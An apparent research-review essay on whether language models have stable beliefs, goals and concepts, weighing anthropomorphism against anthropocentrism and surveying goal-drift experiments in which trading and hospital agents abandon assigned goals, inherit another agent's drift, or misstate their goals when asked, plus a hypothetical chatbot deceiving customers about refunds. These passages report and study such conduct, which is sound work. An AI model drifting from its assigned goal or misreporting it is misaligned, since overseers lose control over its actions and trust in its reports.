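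The other models seem to have drifted partly out of something like habit: they apparently tended to go on doing whatever they had been doing in the transcript. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the models generally drifted much less, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main cause. When the researchers kept the phase but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings, drift increased with the number of such turns. Most of the correlations behind the habit explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

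Another observation suggests that agents have goals from training. When the emails were being designed, blunt demands worked less well than appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest. One email argued that the agent could help pension funds by pursuing profit. An agent that gives up its assigned goal may therefore sometimes be pursuing a more lasting goal from training, and its apparent instability would then be evidence that the trained goal is stable.

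That explanation works only if the agent's concept HELPFUL is the same before and after the email. If being helpful meant serving the fund's manager in one quarter and whoever had written last in the next, the observer would be using one word for two goals. She could test this by sending the agent appeals from several people with conflicting interests and checking whether one rule about whom to help predicted all its responses.

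### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., March 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

The researchers then gave each newer model a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it manage the fund for the next ten quarters. In a separate experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

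| Model | Pressure alone | After GPT-4o mini's drift | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the goal | Takes on the drift | Keeps the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keeps the goal | Takes on the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Keeps the goal | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5.1 | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Adopts the new goal |

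The first column alone would have been misleading about how stable these goals are. Qwen did as well as GPT-5.1 under pressure, but this depended on a transcript that contained only Qwen's own good behaviour.

In the last column, Qwen went on pursuing profit after its instructions had changed, which could be taken for a persistent goal. A person might do the same if their written instructions changed overnight without announcement. The news and emails in that phase also gave reasons to pursue profit, which may have helped keep Qwen doing so. But Qwen also continued GPT-4o mini's purchases when those went against the goal in the prompt. A tendency to continue the pattern in the transcript would explain both results, whereas a persistent desire for profit would explain only the first.

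In Arike and colleagues' experiments, agents that drifted often also misstated their goal when asked for it at the end, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Several of the newer models in Menon and colleagues' tests, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised the right goal but failed to carry it out. After a change of goal, for example, they put new money into the right companies but didn't sell the wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they had abandoned the goal, just as someone who resolves to eat less sugar may finish the biscuits already in the cupboard without giving up the resolution.

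Some of this drift may also have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal much more reliably when told that the budget included shares the fund already held. An agent can't be blamed for keeping its old shares if it reasonably thought the goal concerned only new purchases.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models that followed the system prompt over a user's contrary instructions also resisted drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always obeyed the system prompt and resisted drift well. But Qwen, the next most obedient, was among the models that drifted most readily, so knowing which instruction a model obeys isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a bad example.

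A second environment, a hospital emergency room, gave preliminary evidence that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the task. The agent's system prompt instructed it to put insured patients first, while deaths in the queue and messages from administrators pushed it towards treating the sickest first. An agent that "drifts" here is doing what most people would think right, and it may well have learned that aim in training.

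### "Do what this context calls for"

A single stable goal could explain all this variation if every model wants to do what its context calls for and only the contexts differ. Beckmann and Butlin's claim that models work by adopting a persona that suits the context gives this proposal some support.

When a model took over GPT-4o mini's fund, the system prompt set profit as the goal, but the recent purchases served a different one. Qwen kept making similar purchases, while GPT-5.1 went back to following the prompt. If whatever a model does counts as what its context called for, the proposed goal of doing what the context calls for fits both models, and would have fitted any other purchases they might have made. "It wants to follow the system prompt" is a much better explanation of GPT-5.1's behaviour, because purchases like Qwen's would have shown it to be false.

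The proposal would have more content if someone other than the model decided in advance what the context called for. Researchers could show people each transcript up to the point where the new agent took over, ask them what a sensible agent would do next, and compare their answers with what the models did. If the answers predicted the models' behaviour in trading, in the emergency room and in ordinary conversations, one goal would explain many kinds of behaviour, just as a wish to fit in can explain why someone whispers in a library and shouts at a football match.

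A model might have a stable goal of doing what the context calls for, or it might have a very large number of habits, each triggered by a different kind of prompt. Someone who wants to fit in watches other people before she acts, and asks a friend if she still can't tell what to do. A model that wants to do what the context calls for should likewise question the user or read the project's files more when the prompt is unclear than when it is clear. We wouldn't expect this from a model with only habits, unless asking questions was itself one of the habits.

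Even a model that passed this test would be hard to predict from its goal alone. An observer would still have to know how much weight the model gives to a system prompt compared with 30 quarters of another agent's trades. Menon and colleagues found that this weighting varies from one model to another, and often between runs of the same model after small changes in the context.

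## Whether the attributions, or the requirements, are anthropocentric

When Qwen took over a fund that another model had mismanaged, it kept making the same sort of purchases. If a researcher says that Qwen lost sight of its goal, a critic may object that this describes software as if it were a distracted employee. The researcher could instead argue that Qwen never had a goal, since an employee would have noticed the mistake, but another critic may then ask why an employee should be the standard.

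The first critic objects to anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to something that lacks them), and the second to anthropocentrism (treating the human case as the standard for judging other systems). If the first critic is right, people attribute too many beliefs and goals to language models, but if the second is right, they may attribute too few, because the demand for stable answers and shared concepts is too strict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as opposite errors and borrows the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for the second.

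Both complaints can apply to the same experiment. A researcher who gives a chatbot a personality test written for people may be wrong to assume that the chatbot has a personality, and also that a human test would detect one.

### How researchers describe models

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. They took sentences from the abstracts of research papers, hid the word for the system, and had a small language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if the model judged "he" or "she" the better fit in at least one sentence. Among abstracts that mention language models, the anthropomorphic share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

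The figures measure wording, so we can't infer from them how often researchers are mistaken. "The model knows the capital" might count as anthropomorphic whether or not the model knows it.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with the assumptions behind the words. Someone who thinks of a flattering chatbot as a servile person may try to fix it with prompts about standing up for itself, and never look at how developers trained it. Someone who catches a model making a false statement in one setting may conclude that the whole model is deceptive. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend describing such behaviour as role-play, or using what R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues call a teleological approach, which starts from the problem the system was trained to solve. A system trained to predict text should do better with tasks and phrasings that are common in its training text than with rare ones, even if the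 rare ones are no harder. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern even in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering.

The teleological approach explains why some wordings change a model's answer and others don't, a difference we would treat as noise if we explained the answers by beliefs. But it can't predict what a chatbot will say about the capital of Australia, because that depends on what the chatbot has learned. The two explanations complement each other because we can use the belief to predict the answer and the rarity of the wording to judge when that prediction may fail. Ibrahim and Cheng would probably accept this, since they ask for "both-and" rather than "either-or" and admit that human comparisons have led to useful methods, such as asking a model to work step by step.

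### Is seeing minds a reliable habit?

People readily see minds in things. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around and described a chase and a fight. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, mention an evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a predator for a windblown bush may be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know that the text comes from a program.

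Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, trust the same habit. Their argument has two premises:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, makes suggestions, and corrects its mistakes.
2. Mental capacities come in a network. Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals.

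They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, but they set aside the question of consciousness. Their argument is meant to rest on evidence, so it doesn't depend on any theory of what a belief is. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, they think the mere possibility of a mindless machine that talks like a person is no reason to doubt what we observe.

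They defend the first premise by arguing that people are rarely wrong about what has a mind. If pressed, they would put our accuracy well above 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour lacks one. ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some people, but not for long, whereas people still have the impression that ChatGPT understands them after a vast amount of conversation.

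Freire and colleagues reply that models' accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent chatbot might just produce a stronger illusion. The second reply is better, because our record at detecting minds comes from neighbours, dogs and refrigerators, none of which were trained on human writing and then adjusted until people liked their answers. Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry in a footnote, that we may be detecting people, who happen to have minds, rather than minds themselves. They answer that we also attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That suggests the habit isn't tied to human bodies, but fiction can't show that it is accurate.

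The second premise is stronger, and the word "reliably" brings the argument back to stability. A chatbot that names Madrid as Spain's capital when asked one way and Barcelona when asked another does not reliably answer questions about Spain. The argument gives a reason to think that passing tests of whether answers hold steady matters, but it doesn't replace those tests. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They object that Adam's denial makes the correct answer look like a fluke and leaves him no reason to ask Claude about geography again.

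### What neutral wording leaves out

Freire and colleagues collect several proposals for describing models more cautiously. Instead of "the AI system knows the answer", one could write that its output contains the answer. The text a model produces before answering would be called "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning". A false statement would be called a "mirage" that appears to the user instead of a "hallucination", because "hallucination" suggests that the system normally perceives things. Researchers reporting a test score would make themselves the subject and write that they observed outputs with that score.

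For a single output, "the output contains the word Canberra" is more accurate than "the model believes that Canberra is the capital", because it is certainly true and the belief claim may be false. But suppose the model names Canberra in hundreds of differently worded conversations, and an agent built on it books a diplomat's flight there. The neutral description is true of each case but gives no basis for predicting the next one. Attributing a belief to the model connects the cases, and that attribution could turn out to be false.

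Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about explaining everything a model does by its training to predict text. Such an explanation removes the need for beliefs only if it competes with an explanation in terms of beliefs and is better. An account of a person's neurons doesn't usually compete with an account of their beliefs. And "it was predicting the next token" fits anything the model writes, so it doesn't help predict what the model will write. They make an exception for a model's reports of feelings, because the many descriptions of feelings in the training text explain those reports well enough without any feelings in the model.

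Freire and colleagues also say that treating a system as having beliefs and desires, as Daniel Dennett recommended, implies nothing about what the system is really like. This reading is doubtful because Dennett thought the strategy works by picking out real patterns, as Shevlin points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). If the patterns are real, there is no further fact about belief that an interpretationist needs to be cautious about.

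The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, though. Freire and colleagues allow mental vocabulary as shorthand if its scope is clear. They reject attributing a *human-like* mind to current systems on present evidence, but leave open whether an artificial system could have a very different kind of mind.

### Theories of meaning made for people

Cappelen and Dever accused their own field of anthropocentrism in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), four years before they defended the Whole Hog argument. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what makes that output mean that she is a high risk.

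Their answer begins with externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the system. But philosophers have built externalist theories around people. On one such theory, a man's visual experience represents a snake partly because recognising dangerous snakes gave his ancestors an advantage, and SmartCredit has no ancestors. Kripke's theory of names requires speakers who intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from, and SmartCredit has no intentions about names. Applied literally, both theories imply that SmartCredit's score means nothing. Perhaps they only describe how human thoughts and words get their meaning.

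Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the general pattern of these theories of meaning and dropping whatever is specific to humans. They call this anthropocentric abstraction, and think that theories of animals, pictures and music may need it too. It is hard to know how far to abstract, because a principle like "meaning comes from some relation to the outside world" is too general to explain anything.

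To choose between theories of what an AI system means, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson. Alex thinks he can read character in faces, so he looks at Bea and judges, "She is honest, brave and patient." Bea is none of these, but somebody in New Zealand happens to be all three. If we interpret Alex so as to make most of his beliefs true, "she" refers to the stranger in New Zealand, which is absurd. Williamson's solution is to interpret people so as to maximise what they *know*. Alex knows that the woman he is talking about is in front of him, and only Bea is, so "she" refers to Bea. Cappelen and Dever would instead choose the theory that gives the interpreters the most knowledge, because we attribute meanings to AI systems in order to learn from them.

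So the theory removes human features from the system and then uses human interests to choose between interpretations. Its proponents acknowledge this, and add that artificial systems, if they have interests, might prefer other principles. Choosing by human interests seems harmless for a bank that only wants a credit score, but it is riskier if we want to explain the system's behaviour. Suppose SmartCredit has learned to mark down anyone who follows fans of French film on social media. "High risk" may still be the most useful interpretation for the bank, but an engineer who wants to predict the next score needs to know which accounts the applicant follows.

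### Unfair tests

The same bias can affect how researchers judge a model's abilities. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it. For instance, psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether someone realises that another person is mistaken. A model with only pretraining may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

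Their second kind of bias is to treat any difference between a model's method and ours as proof that its solution won't generalise, even when the model does as well as people. The solution might not generalise, but only further tests can show that.

A third bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", exaggerates how competent people are. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who expects a neural network to be almost perfect at grammar but excuses people's slips as tiredness or inattention. A fair comparison would test both under matched conditions and either excuse such errors in both or count them in both. Sokol and colleagues' conversations about the shape of the Earth included no people for comparison, so they can't show that models give way more easily than people do.

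These are good criticisms, but they can also be used to excuse any failure. Anyone who blames an interfering factor should name it, remove it, and see whether the ability appears. Sometimes it doesn't, as when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the order of the options in political surveys and found no hidden opinion.

### Contents without a human equivalent

A model might also have stable concepts that no person has. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds the crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. These may share a disease or a parasite, or the system may be sorting cases by something no human language has a word for.

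The evidence for such "alien contents" is thin. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. The best description of one neuron was truth, skin or sun, and most neurons got descriptions that covered little of their behaviour. This might be a sign of concepts that we lack, but it could also be because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of these mixtures into features with ordinary names. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that the results don't straightforwardly show alien content.

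They suggest two ways of dealing with a concept we don't have. The first is to find something of ours that corresponds to it closely enough. "Ouch" and "I am in pain" differ in meaning, since one expresses pain and the other reports it, but someone who took the first for the second would usually understand the speaker well enough. The second is to adopt the system's concept by giving it a name. For example, we could introduce "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash. If "gloobish" is just short for that description, we have learned nothing. If it works as "beech" does for someone who defers to botanists, it could pick out the property the system detects, although it isn't clear that people can defer to a machine in this way.

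### Which part of publicity is human?

The main step in Fodor's argument for publicity is that a generalisation covers only things that have the states it mentions. His examples are about people who want water, but this step holds for anything. "Copper conducts electricity" covers two wires only if both are copper, and a generalisation about what wolves do when they believe prey is near covers two wolves only if both have that belief. Likewise, a single psychological law would cover a thousand chatbots only if they all had the states it mentions, even if the psychologist who formulated it were not human.

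How much has to recur, and for how long, depends on the behavior being explained. Human beliefs often have to last for days because people plan days ahead. If a conversation with a chatbot lasts only a minute, a belief that lasts a minute may be enough to explain it.

Intentional explanation also requires the explainer to share concepts with the system, because she uses her own concepts to say what it believes. Chemistry has no such requirement, since a chemist needn't have anything in common with copper. Someone who says that a chatbot believes arthritis affects the joints is using her own concept ARTHRITIS. If all of one company's models shared a concept that no person had, one generalisation could cover them, but nobody could state it in the usual way.

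Donald Davidson's work suggests that the two demands can't be separated so neatly. In the 1970s he argued that if we could not interpret anything a creature said, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language or had a scheme of concepts. We interpret a speaker by assuming that most of her beliefs are true by our standards and that they fit with her desires and actions. Anything that shows she has concepts therefore also shows that she shares many of ours. If Davidson is right, we can recognise a mind only if it shares concepts with us, so this requirement can't be dismissed as a human prejudice.

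Cappelen and Dever have two replies. One is that we might recognise activity as intelligent, and as guided by beliefs and desires, without having any category that matches the distinctions behind it. Suppose a machine sorts stones into two piles, always in the same way, and sorts them again whenever someone mixes them up. We could be sure that it was following some distinction and have no idea which. Their other reply is that Davidson's method needs beliefs, desires or knowledge to work on, and a system might have contents without any of these. Here they say that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, which is odd in a book that attributes desires to ChatGPT. (The chapter comes from an earlier paper of theirs.)

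The first reply is convincing, but Davidson is still partly right, because we see the machine as sorting only if we take it to want the piles kept apart. Shevlin, citing Davidson, imagines a similar case: aliens with cities and art but without our emotions, moods or bodily sensations, perhaps without even hunger or pain. We would need new psychological concepts for much of their lives, but it is hard to see how we could make sense of their behaviour without some rough notion of belief, desire and intention. Davidson's argument therefore seems to show that we must share a basic framework with anything we recognise as a thinker. It doesn't show that we must share every concept, so it leaves room for gloobish.

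### The comparison with animals and infants

Most people accept that a dog runs to its bowl because it believes its owner is about to feed it, although the dog's concept of food can't be much like that of someone who shops and cooks. So a creature can apparently have beliefs that explain its behaviour even if we can't say exactly what they are. Davidson would have disagreed, because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. But this requirement seems to make the human adult the standard, and psychologists have learned a lot about infants without accepting it.

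*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a cognitive science talk, proposes using what researchers have learned from asking the same question about animals, infants, and people whose language is impaired after a brain injury. These researchers have developed ways to answer it without relying on what the subject says.

Language models are in one respect harder to interpret than dogs. Dogs have no words, but they have bodies, needs and ancestors in common with us, which suggests where to start. Language models use our words but lack these other similarities, so we can easily state what one seems to think but can't easily check whether the statement is right. A published test may also be in the model's training text, along with the correct answers.

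The talk also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept". An opponent of anthropocentrism should be wary of the second claim. If every animal and infant has some feature that models lack, that feature may be essential to concepts, or it may just be common among creatures that evolved on Earth. One test is whether attributing the concept still explains a model's behavior when the feature is missing. Suppose a model uses "above" correctly in stories but makes mistakes when arranging shapes on a page. Then attributing the concept ABOVE to it won't explain its drawings, regardless of which features evolved creatures share.

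### Undemanding states and shallow concepts

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position between the Whole Hog thesis and the view that models have no mental states, which they call modest inflationism. They start from Fodor's representationalist account of belief and call any state that satisfies it an "F-belief". F-beliefs may leave out a lot that matters in people, such as emotion and self-awareness, but they say a model that has F-beliefs has a real, if lean, kind of mental state.

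One objection is that this is trivial, because anyone can define a thin sense of "belief" that models satisfy. Defenders of the definition reply that it isn't arbitrary, because it picks out a real and basic kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. They also think everyday usage is a guide to which kind a theory of belief should look for, as it was with plants. Biologists corrected everyday usage by excluding kelp, but that usage still helped them see which natural group the word "plant" fits best. On this view, since so many people now say that chatbots believe things, a theory of belief that excludes chatbots should at least explain why those people are wrong.

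This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't establish that any model has F-beliefs. To show that, researchers need to find internal states that play the role F-beliefs require, and there is still little evidence that models use the states that probes detect.

Shevlin, who also defends modest inflationism, distinguishes mental concepts by how much they imply about mechanism. About 4% of people report having no mental images. Many of them can still work out how an object would look when rotated, and we say that they do this without mental images rather than with a different sort of mental image. MENTAL IMAGE is therefore a fairly "deep" concept, which requires a particular mechanism as well as the right performance. NAUSEA is also deep. BELIEF and DESIRE are "shallow", because we apply them based on stable patterns of behaviour and care little about what produces those patterns. A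 machine whose internal mechanisms differ from ours might therefore have beliefs, but it is unlikely to feel nausea.

He uses this distinction to assess three frameworks. On the "mindless machines" view, models have no mental states. This view often rests on the idea that a complete description of the algorithm leaves nothing for psychology to explain, which would rule out human minds too. On the "mere roleplay" view, talk of beliefs is a useful fiction. This works well for some claims, such as a promise by a Claude model running a vending machine to make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie. But when an actor plays an angry man, her own intentions explain the performance. If nobody is behind the model's role, it is puzzling that the fiction predicts so well. Shevlin therefore leans towards a third view, on which models are "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions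 but perhaps little else.

He also suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs, and how much emotion goes with it. A chatbot often loses what it learns from a user when the context window ends, whereas a person can learn something in a moment and keep it for life. But human beliefs also vary. Someone's belief about where she left her glasses is short-lived and unemotional, while her religious beliefs are usually lasting and emotional.

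Representationalists will object that Shevlin calls belief shallow, which is what they deny. He recognises this and replies that the answer depends on what we are looking for. A certain type of light-sensitive cell is essential to explaining how vertebrates see, but not to explaining how animals in general see, since many insects and molluscs use another type. Human beliefs and some states of language models may likewise belong to a single kind, but whether they do remains to be discovered.

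Both positions relax the requirements for believing something rather than merely repeating it, but they do much less to relax the requirements on concepts. Shevlin explicitly sets aside the question of how a model's states get their content. Even a shallow belief about arthritis has to be about arthritis, and it can explain two different answers only if it is about arthritis in both.

Beliefs and goals may not come as a pair, either. A forum post, *Making the “stance” explicit*, suggests that it helps a lot to think of base models as having beliefs, but hardly at all to think of them as having goals. If so, the links in Cappelen and Dever's network are looser than they suppose. The post also warns that explaining behavior by beliefs and desires may itself be anthropocentric. Nobody explains the shapes of a huge starling flock that way, and some of what models do may need a new kind of explanation.

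### What each complaint would change

The two complaints lead to different next steps in the same situation.

| Situation | To avoid anthropomorphism | To avoid anthropocentrism |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer changes when the user rewords the question | Check whether one wording is much more common in ordinary text | Remove interference such as the order of the options, and give people the same test |
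| An agent drifts away from its assigned goal | Don't call it bored or disloyal | Don't decide that it had no goal because no employee would fail in that way |
| A unit inside a model responds to an odd mixture of things | Don't name it after the nearest human concept | Don't dismiss it as noise before checking what it predicts |
| A chatbot says that it is sad | Look first to the training text for an explanation | Allow that it may have some state of its own that no human word fits |

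These steps are compatible, but the two sides disagree about what to believe before the results are in. Freire and colleagues would withhold the attribution until there is evidence for the underlying capacity, while Cappelen and Dever would accept it unless there is evidence against it.

Crediting a chatbot with knowledge or reasoning may be riskier for users than crediting it with consciousness. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with consciousness were not. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused the trust, but it suggests that warning people that "this chatbot has no feelings" would do little to stop them from relying on wrong answers. A warning about the topics on which its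 answers are unstable might do more.

Shevlin thinks developers should stop their models from claiming deep states that they plausibly lack, such as emotions and bodily sensations, but should let them talk about what they believe or want. He expects courts to face the question too, for instance if they have to decide whether a company's chatbot deceived a customer. In his view, that depends more on whether there is a stable pattern across many contexts than on the metaphysics of mind. One false statement about a refund would not be enough, but "deceit" would be a much better description if the chatbot gave the right refund policy whenever the truth suited the company and a wrong one whenever it didn't, however customers phrased the question.
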